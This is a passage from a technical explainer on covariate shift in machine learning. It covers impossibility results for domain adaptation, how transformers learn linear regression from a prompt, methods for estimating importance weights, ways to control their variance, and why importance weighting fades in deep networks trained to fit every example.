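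The irrelevant direction is not a spurious feature as defined earlier, because it predicts the label only in the particular sample, not in the source distribution. A statistician could still call its chance weight a spurious correlation. More source data would reduce this weight towards zero, but would not remove the colour rule from the original Coloured MNIST.

Ge and colleagues argue that theory for well-specified models is increasingly relevant because large modern models can represent almost any relation. That would eliminate misspecification, but their theorems also require a unique best fit and, in the logistic example, a sample larger than a multiple of d⁴(1 + r⁶), a threshold they concede may not be tight. A network with more parameters than training examples usually has many perfect fits, so enlarging the model class can eliminate misspecification but leave the source data insufficient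 to determine which fit is right on the target.

### The source data contain none of the relevant inputs

Suppose the source contains only the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). The functions y = x and y = x² both fit it perfectly, but they predict 2 and 4 at x = 2. More data from the same source cannot help choose between them. In linear regression, the same thing happens when a direction has zero source variance. Σ_source then has no inverse, and every slope along that direction fits equally well.

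Missing support does not always cause failure. In the logistic example, the source and target spheres overlap only in a set of probability zero, yet the excess error goes to zero as n grows. This happens because the model class is correct and the weights learned on one sphere also determine the label probabilities on the other. Similarly, if y is known to be a multiple of x², its value at x = 1 determines its value at x = 2. On inputs without source data, the prediction depends on assumptions about the function.

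*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that covariate shift is only a weak assumption about the function. In one example, many evenly spaced points lie between 0 and 1. The source distribution is uniform over every other point, all labelled 0, and the target distribution is uniform over the points in between, all labelled 1. No input occurs in both, so p(y|x) cannot conflict and the covariate-shift assumption holds. The two input distributions are also similar, because the probabilities they give to any interval differ by at most the probability of one point. The classifiers are thresholds, which predict 1 to the left of some value and 0 to the right. A threshold that fits the source labels perfectly classifies at most one target point correctly.

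Their theorem extends this to every learning algorithm. For any class of classifiers with limited flexibility (finite VC dimension) on an infinite input space, one can choose source and target distributions that are as similar as one likes in the above sense. For every algorithm and every number of labelled source and unlabelled target examples, some labelling rule then satisfies covariate shift but makes the algorithm do no better than random guessing (a target error of at least 1/2) with probability at least 1/2.

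The proof uses two labelling rules that agree on all source inputs. On the target inputs, one rule makes every label 1 and the other makes every label 0. The algorithm receives the same data under either rule, so its output does not depend on which rule is correct. Any classifier's target errors under the two rules add up to 1, so its error is at least 1/2 under at least one of them.

A companion theorem shows that replacing the similarity condition with the assumption that some classifier in the class has low error on both distributions is not enough either. An earlier result by Ben-David and others, from 2006, shows that the two conditions together are enough, but the covariate-shift assumption is then redundant.

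Real labels seldom alternate between neighbouring points, but this smoothness is an additional assumption that does not follow from covariate shift. Ben-David and colleagues also point out that when the space of possible inputs is very large, the same input is unlikely to occur in both samples. Two cameras will practically never produce the same photograph pixel for pixel, so any labels people give the two sets of pictures will be consistent with covariate shift. In such a domain, assuming covariate shift is useful only together with some idea of which pictures should have similar labels.

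The difficulty does not come only from allowing arbitrary labelling rules. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) assumes that a small known class contains a perfect classifier for the target, and adds strong conditions on how source and target are related. The total number of examples a learner needs still grows without limit as the input space grows. But in some settings, most of those examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often cheap to collect, and the learner needs only the usual number of labelled source examples.

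Learned features have a similar limit. According to *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022), if a representation learned without information about the target domain is useful on some non-trivial target domain, it is worse than predicting from a constant on infinitely many others. Those domains include inputs that are absent from the source domain, where the labels can be anything.

These are all worst-case results, and a user may have good reason to think the worst case is improbable. Dong, Liu and Mao, in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, therefore treat the true classifier as random. They prove a lower bound on any learner's risk that depends on how uncertain the target labels remain once the source data and the unlabelled target inputs are known. If the two labelling rules in the proof above were equally probable, each target label would remain as uncertain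 as a coin toss. Someone who was nearly sure that neighbouring points share a label would have little uncertainty left, but would be confidently wrong in the example with alternating labels.

A change in users or equipment can give a model inputs that its training data did not cover. A controller's own errors can also lead it into situations that were not in its training data.

### Transformers that learn regression from a prompt

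Neural networks can fail in this way even on a task that a textbook method solves exactly. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can perform *in-context learning*, inferring a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) studies this with linear regression. Each prompt contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = wᵀxᵢ and ends with a query input x_query, for which the network must predict wᵀx_query. The vector w is new in every prompt, but the training inputs always come from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Λ.

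For a simplified transformer with one linear attention layer, they proved what training converges to. If the training prompts are long, the prediction for a prompt with M examples is approximately

ŷ = x_queryᵀ Λ⁻¹ (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ

In a long prompt, the average of yᵢxᵢ is close to Λw, so multiplying it by Λ⁻¹ gives approximately w, and the prediction is close to the correct answer. Least squares uses almost the same formula, but with the inverse of the prompt's own second-moment matrix. The network uses a matrix learned in training, which is right only while the inputs still have covariance Λ.

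If every input is multiplied by c while w stays the same, the average of yᵢxᵢ becomes c²Λw. The network still multiplies this average by Λ⁻¹, so its prediction is c² times the correct value. Doubling all inputs makes the prediction four times the correct value, whereas least squares still gets it right. This is covariate shift with the whole prompt as the input, because the labels have no noise and a prompt with at least as many independent examples as dimensions determines the answer exactly at any scale.

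The same network can handle a w unlike those in training and, in a long prompt, a query from a different distribution than the examples. It fails when the distribution of the examples changes, because the learned matrix no longer matches them.

Training on varied inputs does not fix the one-layer model. Zhang and colleagues drew each input variance afresh for every prompt from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The trained model's predictions averaged only a third of the correct value, even though the test prompts came from the same distribution as the training prompts. The model fails because it is misspecified. Its layer has a single learned matrix but would need a different one for each covariance.

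They also trained larger, nonlinear transformers with the architecture of the language model GPT-2 on regression in 20 dimensions. They trained some only on inputs with variance 1 in every direction, and others on inputs with randomly drawn variances. The inputs in the test prompts had randomly drawn variances multiplied by 1, 4 or 9.

The networks trained on inputs with fixed variances handled random variances at the original scale but failed when the variances were 4 or 9 times as large. Networks trained on random variances did better on the larger inputs but still did not match least squares at 9 times the variance. Since varied training data helped, the narrow range of training inputs was at least part of the cause of the failure.

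The error also jumped when a test prompt contained more examples than any training prompt. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the network's position encodings, learned values that mark each place in the prompt. Training never updates the values for places beyond the longest training prompt, so they remain random. If they are right, the jump comes from missing support in the length of the prompt, not from the numbers in the examples.

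A later study, *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), also varied its training data, drawing a new variance between 0 and 2 for each input coordinate in every training sequence. Its test distributions included one in which every coordinate had variance 4. It reports that the varied training improved the network's handling of shifted inputs.

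The learned matrix could be called a shortcut only in the everyday sense that it saves the network from estimating each prompt's covariance. It does not exploit a spurious feature. The examples in the prompt determine the answer in the same way at every scale, and the network uses the right examples but normalises them incorrectly. The experiments used small networks trained only on artificial regression problems, so they show that this failure can happen in a transformer but give little evidence of how often it happens in large language models.

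### Photographs

Shortcuts are harder to rule out with natural data because nobody has a complete list of the features a network uses. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* mentions ImageNet-ES as an example of covariate shift. In this collection of photographs, Baek and colleagues (2024) varied the surroundings and the camera sensor but not the kinds of object. Suppose a network does worse on the darker pictures in such a collection. It may have seen too few dark pictures to recognise objects in them, or it may have relied on a background texture that poor light conceals. Keeping the kinds of object the same does not rule out either explanation.

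The brighter line that Nagarajan and colleagues added to CIFAR-10 pictures is clearer evidence. Because they added it artificially, they knew that it had no correlation with the class. Researchers cannot be certain of this when the camera or hospital changes.

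## How does importance weighting correct covariate shift, and when does it help?

Importance weighting trains on source data but gives more weight to examples whose inputs are more common in the target. The *importance weight* of an input is the density ratio

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

and weighted training chooses the model f with the lowest value of (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). An example whose input is four times as common in the target as in the source counts four times. The method needs labelled source examples and a way to estimate w(x), usually from unlabelled target inputs, but no target labels.

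The idea comes from survey sampling. In 1952, Horvitz and Thompson proposed an estimator for surveys that are more likely to sample some people than others. It divides each response by the respondent's probability of entering the sample. If a survey samples one city resident in 1,000 and one villager in 100, each city respondent represents 1,000 people and each village respondent represents 100.

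A source dataset is often a biased selection from the target population in the same way. If the probability of selection depends only on x, Bayes' rule gives

w(x) = P(selected) / P(selected | x)

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) attributes the corresponding theorem to a 2004 paper by Zadrozny. The formula does not correct the bias if, among examples with the same x, selection also depends on the label.

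Shimodaira applied the idea to prediction in a 2000 paper that is the standard reference for covariate shift. He weighted each source example's log-likelihood by the density ratio and showed that this is sometimes worse than using no weights.

### Why the weights work

The average weighted loss on the source equals the average loss on the target. The proof has four steps.

1. Write out the average over the source support: E_source[w(x) ℓ] = Σₓ p_source(x) w(x) Σ_y p_source(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y).
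2. Substitute the definition of w(x). The factor p_source(x) cancels, which leaves Σₓ p_target(x) Σ_y p_source(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y).
3. Replace p_source(y|x) with p_target(y|x), which is the same under covariate shift.
4. Extend the sum from the source support to all target inputs. This changes nothing if the source support covers the target support, and the result is E_target[ℓ].

Step 3 fails in the original Coloured MNIST. Colour and shape indicate different labels in 30% of images from the training environment where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, and in 70% of test images. In that training environment, predicting from colour is right for 75% of these conflicting images and 96% of the others. With exact importance weights, the estimated test accuracy of the colour rule is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.96, or about 81%, but its true test accuracy is 10%. The estimate is too high because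 the weights correct the proportion of conflicting images, while the labels still follow the training relation between colour and label.

In the digits that Ahuja and colleagues selected, p(y|x) is stable, and the same weighting correctly estimates the colour rule's test accuracy. Pictures whose colour disagrees with their label get a weight of 9, and the rest get 1/9. In the weighted data, colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, as in the test environment, so the colour rule's weighted accuracy is 10%. Importance weighting can therefore expose a shortcut, and in principle correct it, if the shortcut failed because of covariate shift.

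When step 4 fails, the weighted loss leaves out every target input that the source lacks. The average weight on the source is then below 1, because it equals the target probability of the source support. No choice of weights can make up for the missing inputs, because the source has no examples of them to weight.

### The weighted line

In the earlier example with y = x², the inputs 0, 1 and 2 have importance weights of 0.10/0.45 = 2/9, 0.45/0.45 = 1 and 0.45/0.10 = 4.5. Weighted least squares on unlimited source data gives the line 2.37x − 0.95 instead of 1.63x − 0.21.

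The mean squared error on the target falls from 0.488 to 0.189, the lowest any straight line can achieve there. On the source it rises from 0.189 to 0.488. The new line is still misspecified, but most of its error has moved from x = 2, which is common in the target, to x = 0, which is rare there.

The cost is that the fit now depends heavily on the tenth of the source examples with x = 2. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision:

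n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² ≈ n / E_source[w(x)²]

Here the average squared weight is 2.50, so the effective sample size is about 40% of n. For the selected digits it is only about 12%, because a tenth of the pictures have a weight of 9.

### Estimating the weights

In practice the two densities are unknown, so most methods estimate their ratio directly from source inputs and unlabelled target inputs. Estimating each density and dividing is error-prone because density estimation is difficult with many features, and a small error in a small denominator produces a large error in the ratio.

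A *source-versus-target classifier* turns this into an ordinary prediction task. One pools n_source source inputs and n_target target inputs and trains a classifier to predict which set each came from. If P̂(target|x) is its estimated probability, then

ŵ(x) = (n_source / n_target) × P̂(target|x) / (1 − P̂(target|x))

With 1,000 inputs from each distribution in the example, about 100 source inputs and 450 target inputs have x = 2. A good classifier gives this input a 450/550 probability of coming from the target distribution, so the odds are 4.5, which is the correct weight. The first factor corrects for unequal sample sizes. The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, not just on the correct side of one half. Near 1, even small errors matter, since raising the estimated probability from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the weight.

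*Kernel mean matching* chooses weights that make the weighted source inputs resemble the target inputs on average. Matching only the mean of x is not enough. In the example, weights of 0.47, 0.5 and 5.63 would also move the mean to the target's 1.35. The method therefore matches the averages of a large family of functions at once, by minimising

‖ (1/n) Σ ŵᵢ K(xᵢ, ·) − (1/m) Σ K(x′ⱼ, ·) ‖²

where xᵢ are the n source inputs, x′ⱼ are the m target inputs, and the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. It produces a weight for each source example without needing a formula for w(x).

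The *Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure* (KLIEP) fits a function ŵ(x) so that ŵ(x) p_source(x) is close to p_target(x) in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Part of that divergence does not depend on ŵ, so KLIEP only needs to maximise the average of log ŵ(x′ⱼ) over the target inputs. The weights must be non-negative and average 1 on the source. Without the second condition, scaling up all the weights would increase the objective indefinitely.

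*Least-squares importance fitting* minimises the squared error E_source[(ŵ(x) − w(x))²]. This seems to require the unknown w(x), but the cross term E_source[ŵ(x) w(x)] is equal to E_target[ŵ(x)]. Up to a constant, the objective is therefore

E_source[ŵ(x)²] − 2 E_target[ŵ(x)]

which one can estimate from the two samples. The unconstrained version, uLSIF, models ŵ(x) as a weighted sum of chosen functions φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on. Let H be the matrix of average products φⱼφₖ over the source inputs and h the list of averages of φⱼ over the target inputs. With a penalty γ on large coefficients, the solution is (H + γI)⁻¹h, where I is the identity matrix. It takes one matrix calculation, after which one sets any negative weights to zero.

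All these estimates become less accurate as the source and target distributions differ more. Kimura and Hino describe a remedy by Rhodes and colleagues called telescoping. It constructs a chain of intermediate datasets between source and target, then multiplies the estimated ratios between neighbours. A weight of 10,000 could then be the product of four ratios of about 10, each of which is easier to estimate.

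### Limiting the variance

Even exact weights can make training unstable. If the loss is never above 1, the variance of the average weighted loss is at most E_source[w(x)²]/n, so the second moment of the weights determines how much data the method needs. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) bases its guarantees on this quantity.

Importance weights can have an infinite second moment even when the source and target distributions have the same support. Suppose the source is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the target has mean 1 and the same standard deviation, the weights have no upper limit, but their second moment is only 2.72. If the target instead has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, the second moment is infinite because the target's tails are too heavy relative to the source's.

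Several methods reduce large weights at the cost of some bias:

- *Power weights* replace w(x) with w(x)^λ for some λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 gives ERM and λ = 1 gives full weighting. Shimodaira proposed these in the same paper.
- *Clipping* replaces every weight above a threshold D with D.
- *Relative weights* divide p_target(x) by the mixture α p_target(x) + (1 − α) p_source(x) instead of by p_source(x) alone. They never exceed 1/α.

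The table applies them to the straight line, with noise-free labels and unlimited data.

| Weighting | Weights at x = 0, 1 and 2 | Fitted line | Target error | Source error | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (ERM) | 1, 1, 1 | 1.63x − 0.21 | 0.488 | 0.189 | 100% of n |
| Relative, α = ½ | 0.36, 1, 1.64 | 2.00x − 0.58 | 0.264 | 0.264 | 78% |
| Power, λ = ½ | 0.47, 1, 2.12 | 2.00x − 0.51 | 0.252 | 0.252 | 76% |
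| Clipped at 2 | 0.22, 1, 2 | 2.21x − 0.84 | 0.211 | 0.395 | 64% |
| Full | 0.22, 1, 4.5 | 2.37x − 0.95 | 0.189 | 0.488 | 40% |

Taking the square root of the weights removes about four fifths of the avoidable target error and keeps three quarters of the effective sample size.

*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) shows why clipping can also help with large samples. They study a flexible regression method, assuming that the weights may be unbounded but have finite moments of every order. Their guarantee for exact weights improves more slowly with n than it would if the weights were bounded. If the clipping threshold grows with n at a suitable rate, the guarantee comes arbitrarily close to the faster rate. The threshold has to grow because any fixed threshold would leave a bias that doesn't vanish as n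 increases.

#### Doubly robust correction

A *doubly robust* estimate combines weighting with a second model, so that either can compensate for errors in the other. The approach comes from statistical work on missing data and causal effects. To estimate a trained model's target error, for example, one first fits a function g(x) that predicts its loss ℓ at each input. The estimate is

(1/m) Σ g(x′ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ ŵ(xᵢ)(ℓᵢ − g(xᵢ))

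The first sum averages the predicted loss over the target inputs. The second uses weighted source examples to correct errors in that prediction. If e(x) is the true expected loss at x, the bias of the whole estimate is

E_source[(ŵ(x) − w(x))(e(x) − g(x))]

The bias is zero if either the weights or the loss predictions are exact, and small if both are nearly right. The variance tends to be lower than with weighting alone, because the large weights multiply only the part of the loss that g failed to predict. On target inputs outside the source support, however, the estimate relies entirely on g.

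#### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Choosing λ, a clipping threshold or a model class requires an estimate of target error. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out source examples, would choose the wrong line in the example because the unweighted line has the lower source error. Importance-weighted cross-validation multiplies each held-out loss by w(x). Kimura and Hino show that the resulting estimate of target error is almost unbiased under covariate shift.

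They also cite experiments by Kouw and Loog from 2016 in which several versions of weighted estimation consistently underestimated the error. Rare inputs with large weights could produce this pattern without contradicting the theory. Suppose an input has source probability 0.001 and target probability 0.45, so its weight is 450. About 90% of samples of 100 examples will not contain it. If the model does badly on this input, the estimate will be too low in all of those samples and far too high in the rest. These errors cancel out when averaged over all samples, but a researcher has only one sample to estimate from.

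### When weighting beats ordinary training

Weighting reduces the bias that comes from fitting a misspecified model to the wrong distribution of inputs, but increases variance. The next table shows both effects on the average excess error on the target. The labels are y = x² plus noise with variance 10, which is large because x² is only between 0 and 4. The weights are exact, and each sample contains the three inputs in exactly their source proportions.

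| Source examples | Line, no weights | Line, square-root weights | Line, full weights | Quadratic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 2.55 | 2.86 |
| 60 | 1.01 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

With 20 examples, noise causes most of the error and the unweighted line is best. With 60, partial weighting is best. With 200 or more, both partial and full weighting clearly improve the line, but switching to the quadratic helps more. Weighting has no effect on the quadratic, which fits the average label at each input exactly. Full weighting is therefore most useful when there are enough data for bias to matter but some reason to keep a model that is too simple, such as needing a formula that people can check.

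If the true relation were a straight line, weighting would have no bias to remove. It would only raise the excess error from 3.15σ²/n to 4.72σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance.

#### Models with a fixed number of parameters

Shimodaira showed that, for large samples, unweighted maximum likelihood has the lowest error of all weighted-likelihood methods if the model is well specified. If the model is misspecified, unweighted maximum likelihood converges to the best model for the source inputs, and weighting is needed to reach the best model for the target. In *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014) described the problem as a game in which an adversary chooses the test distribution. They similarly concluded that reweighting does not always help, because test error also depends on whether the model class is correct.

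As explained earlier, Ge and colleagues extended the well-specified half of this result from weighted-likelihood methods to all algorithms. For weighted maximum likelihood they prove an error bound proportional, up to a logarithmic factor, to

tr(G H⁻¹) / n

where H is the average second derivative of the loss on the target. G is the source average of w(x)² times the outer product of the loss gradient with itself, so large weights enter squared. This bound holds for misspecified models too, but it requires an upper limit on the weights, which unweighted maximum likelihood does not need. When the model is well specified, the trace is at least as large as the corresponding trace without weights.

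Their evidence for weighting is narrower than their evidence against it. For misspecified models, they construct one combination of distributions and model classes and prove only that no algorithm beats weighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in that case.

#### Kernel regression

More flexible models make misspecification less likely, but they do not always make weighting unnecessary. Kernel ridge regression chooses a function f from a class defined by a kernel, by minimising

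(1/n) Σ v(xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²

where the weights v(x) may or may not be the exact importance weights, and the penalty λ‖f‖² discourages complicated functions. Different kernels give anything from straight lines to classes that can approximate almost any function.

Gogolashvili and colleagues bound the distance between the fitted function and the best function in the class for the target. The first part of their bound shrinks as n grows. The second is the distance between the best function for the target inputs and the best function for the input distribution implied by the weights v(x). If the class contains the true function, that function is best for both distributions, so the second part is zero for any weights. We can then choose the weights that give the lowest variance, even if those are equal weights. If the class does not contain the true function, the second part can remain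 no matter how much data we collect.

They present this as evidence that misspecified nonparametric models need weighting, but the theorem applies only when the class contains a best approximation to the true function. The Gaussian kernel, a popular choice, can approximate any reasonable function as closely as one likes, so if the true function is outside its class, there is no best approximation because a closer one always exists. The permanent bias arises only with more limited classes, such as polynomial kernels, approximations that use a fixed number of random features, and kernels that add up separate effects of each input variable.

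Cortes, Mansour and Mohri recommended choosing weights by balancing their closeness to w(x) against their second moment. Gogolashvili and colleagues' result implies that the choice should also depend on the model class, because the same approximate weights can be harmless for a flexible model but leave a simple one with a bias that more data won't remove.

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2023), in *Optimally Tackling Covariate Shift in RKHS-Based Nonparametric Regression*, assume that the function class contains the true function. According to Ge and colleagues' summary of this work, unweighted kernel ridge regression with a suitable penalty is optimal for many kernels if the importance weights are bounded. If the weights are unbounded but have a finite second moment, a version with clipped weights is optimal.

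This seems to conflict with Ge and colleagues' result, in which unweighted training is best even if the weights are unbounded. The results probably differ because Ge and colleagues consider a fixed number of parameters and a sample large enough to estimate all of them. A kernel method can have infinitely many parameters and needs a penalty, which pulls the fitted function away from the true one in any finite sample. The weights affect where that error falls, much as they do for a model class that is too simple. A well-specified model can therefore benefit from weighting if a penalty restricts it strongly and the target has many inputs that are rare in the source.

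#### Many features

With many features, large weights are hard to avoid, and even a modest shift in each feature can make full weighting useless. Suppose the source has d independent Gaussian features with standard deviation 1, and the target differs only in that each mean is higher by δ. The second moment of the weights is exp(dδ²). If δ is 0.5, the effective sample size is 78% of n with one feature and 8% with ten. With 40 features it is about n/22,000, so a million examples would give an effective sample size of about 45.

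D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2021) prove a general result of this kind in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*. Their setting is causal inference, where the two distributions are those of treated and untreated people. Researchers commonly assume that everyone's probability of treatment stays a fixed distance away from 0 and 1, which limits the density ratio between the groups. D'Amour and colleagues show that this assumption also limits the average difference between the groups' feature means, and that this limit tightens as the number of features grows. Adding features to make a stable p(y|x) more plausible therefore makes adequate overlap less plausible.

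Sometimes a few features are enough to compute the weights. If a model's expected loss depends on x only through some features z, then weighting by p_target(z)/p_source(z) gives the correct average loss, and the second moment of this ratio is never larger than that of w(x). For example, a model that recognises digits by shape alone needs no correction when the frequency of colours changes, as long as the mix of shapes stays the same. If the model also uses colour, z has to include colour.

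#### Unbounded weights that have to be estimated

Unbounded weights are not always a serious problem. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give an example in which the source is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target has density −log(x). The weight goes to infinity as x approaches 0, but its second moment is 2, so the effective sample size is half of n.

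Such weights are difficult to estimate, however. The functions in a standard kernel class are bounded, so none of them can equal a ratio that goes to infinity. Liu and colleagues get around this in three steps:

1. Estimate the relative weight r(x) = w(x) / (αw(x) + 1 − α), which is at most 1/α.
2. Clip the estimate slightly below 1/α, with a limit that rises as the sample grows.
3. Convert it back with w(x) = (1 − α)r(x) / (1 − αr(x)).

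With α = ½, a weight of 4.5 becomes 1.64, and the last step converts it back to 4.5. Relative weights normally add stability but introduce a permanent bias, whereas here they are only an intermediate step.

Regression with these estimated weights learns at nearly the best possible rate if all moments of the weights are finite and there are enough unlabelled inputs. In the least smooth case that the theorem allows, the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution has to grow as the square of the number of labelled examples. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labelled examples would require a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution. The theorem also assumes that the kernel class contains the true function. Liu and colleagues leave open the misspecified case, where the argument for weighting is strongest.

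#### Averaging over different strengths

The best strength of weighting depends on the noise, the size of the shift and the degree of misspecification, which are usually unknown in advance. Zhang and colleagues therefore fit a linear model with each of several exponents λ, such as 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, and average the resulting models. They choose each model's share by minimising the squared difference between the averaged predictions and those of the fully weighted model on target inputs, plus a penalty for variance. The first term favours removing bias, and the second favours smaller exponents.

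Zhang and colleagues prove that if the linear model is misspecified, the average eventually does as well as the best possible mixture of the candidates. They also prove that if the model is correct and the penalty grows with the sample size, the average consists almost entirely of candidates with exponents close to zero. Both proofs assume that the importance weights are bounded and estimated accurately enough.

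The pattern in the table above appeared in simulations with a misspecified linear model. Unweighted least squares was particularly competitive when samples were small and labels were noisy, and stronger weighting did better as the noise decreased.

They also trained models to predict birth weight on 50 to 200 records of American births in 2016 and tested them on births in 2024. The inputs included the mother's age, health and smoking, and the length of the pregnancy. For each method, they measured the gap between its squared error and that of the best method in the same trial, then averaged the gap over 1,000 trials. With 50 training records, the average gap was 0.0142 squared kilograms for full weighting, 0.0112 for no weighting and 0.0103 for their average. With 200 records, the gaps were 0.0010, 0.0009 and 0.0005.

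Full weighting did worst of the ten methods at every sample size, and clipping the largest tenth of the weights barely improved it. With so few records, the extra variance from weighting probably outweighed any reduction in bias. The relation between the inputs and birth weight may also have changed between 2016 and 2024, and importance weights could not have corrected that change.

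## Does importance weighting work in deep networks?

Importance weights change a model that has to accept errors on some training examples to reduce errors on others, like the straight line in the previous section. A deep network can often fit every training example. If the loss is zero on every example, the weighted average is also zero whatever the weights, so they don't favour one such solution over another. Whether the weights still affect the trained network depends on the length of training, regularisation and the loss function.

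### Cats, dogs and paraphrases

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (first released in 2018), Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images of each. They tested class-weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 by reducing the weight of one class. For each ratio, they trained the network for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) from nine random initialisations.

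Early in training, networks trained with more weight on dogs classified more test images as dogs. This effect faded, and by the end the class weights had no clear relation to the share of images classified as dogs. This was true of cats and dogs, of images from the other eight classes and of random noise. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that had the same class weights but different random initialisations. The first figure is slightly inflated relative to the second because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over the nine initialisations before computing it.

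The effect of the weights also faded in a small network on two-dimensional data and in BERT, a pretrained language model, here fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, BERT's predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. People normally fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so the weights would still have an effect in ordinary use.

L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the parameters, preserved part of the importance weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training, did not. After 1,000 epochs, the importance weights still had an effect in a ResNet with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, but not in one without it, and Byrd and Lipton could not explain the difference.

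Removing examples did have a lasting effect. Networks trained on fewer cats than dogs classified more images as dogs, and weighting the cats more heavily did not correct this.

### Why the effect fades

The mechanism is visible with two training points. A classifier gives each input x the score ax + b and predicts +1 or −1 from the sign. The point x = 1 has label +1 and weight k, and the point x = −1 has label −1 and weight 1. With the exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy on examples that the model classifies confidently and correctly, the weighted loss is

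k·exp(−(a + b)) + exp(−(a − b))

For a given slope a, the best b is ln(k)/2, which puts the boundary at −ln(k)/(2a). The larger weight moves the boundary away from the more heavily weighted point, but only by adding the constant b to every score. For k = 256, b is 2.8, whatever the slope.

At the best b, the loss is 2√k·exp(−a). It keeps falling as the slope a grows, so gradient descent never stops increasing a. The table is for k = 256, with very small steps from a = 0 and b always at its best value. Training time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

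| Slope a | Training time | Boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4.6 | −0.55 |
| 10 | 690 | −0.28 |
| 17 | 750,000 | −0.16 |
| 50 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | −0.055 |

The boundary moves slowly because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. Most predictions can stop depending on the importance weights much sooner. If a network scores most test images above 10 or below −10, a shift of 2.8 will change few of its decisions.

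L2 regularisation stops the slope from growing. With a penalty of (μ/2)a², the slope settles at about 8.3 for μ = 0.001 and 4.3 for μ = 0.1, which puts the boundary at −0.34 and −0.64 respectively. For μ = 1 the boundary is at −1.09, so the classifier misclassifies the lighter point. The size of the correction therefore depends on both μ and k, and the theory of importance weights provides no way to choose μ. Byrd and Lipton make the same objection to relying on L2 regularisation. Dropout does not penalise large scores, which would explain why it did not preserve the effect of the weights.

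As a grows, the boundary approaches zero, halfway between the points, which gives the max-margin classifier described earlier. Soudry and colleagues had proved that gradient descent with cross-entropy approaches the max-margin classifier on any linearly separable data. That result led Byrd and Lipton to run their experiments. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why weights cannot change this limit. Weighting an example by 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies do not move the max-margin boundary.

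This limits what importance weighting can do about shortcuts. Exact weights reveal that the colour rule is unreliable in the digits that Ahuja and colleagues selected, but the geometric skew that Nagarajan and colleagues described is a property of the max-margin classifier itself. A linear classifier trained until it converges to the max-margin solution relies on colour as much with the weights as without them.

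### What the weights do before the limit

Real training stops long before the limit. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, studied how weights affect the approach to it. For a linear classifier on n separable examples, they proved that after t steps the distance from the max-margin direction is at most a constant times

(ln n + KL(p\*‖w) + M) / (γ\* ln t)

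Here γ\* is the largest achievable margin, and every weight lies between 1/M and M before rescaling. KL(p\*‖w) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p\* and the rescaled weights. p\* lists how much each example contributes to the max-margin boundary, with zeros for examples far from it.

The weights affect the numerator but not the limit. Because ln t grows slowly, the numerator can matter for a very long time. Weights concentrated on examples near the boundary speed up convergence, but they don't correct for covariate shift, because the inputs that become more common in the target distribution may be far from the boundary.

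If the data are not linearly separable, some of the effect of importance weights is permanent. Xu and colleagues split such a dataset into a separable part and a remainder, and show that the importance weights determine the solution on the remainder. This could matter when training only a linear layer on top of a fixed network, since that layer may be unable to fit every example. Noisy labels alone do not make the effect last. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the cat and dog labels, but their network could still fit them all, and the importance weights again had little effect.

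Xu and colleagues also bound a deep network's target error under true covariate shift, assuming equal support. For any margin γ, the bound has two main terms. One is the importance-weighted share of training examples with a margin below γ. The other is proportional to

√(E_source[w(x)²]) / (γ√n)

which is about 1/(γ√n_eff). A small effective sample size therefore weakens the guarantee even if the training loss was unweighted.

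When the network fits all the data, setting γ to its smallest margin makes the first term of the bound zero. The importance weights used in training then matter only through the size of that margin. Xu and colleagues argue that these weights should follow the true density ratio, because examples common in the target will then tend to get larger margins. Their argument relies on an upper bound, which may not track the actual error. Their supporting simulation used a network with five hidden units and changed the proportions of two classes.

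### Changing the loss

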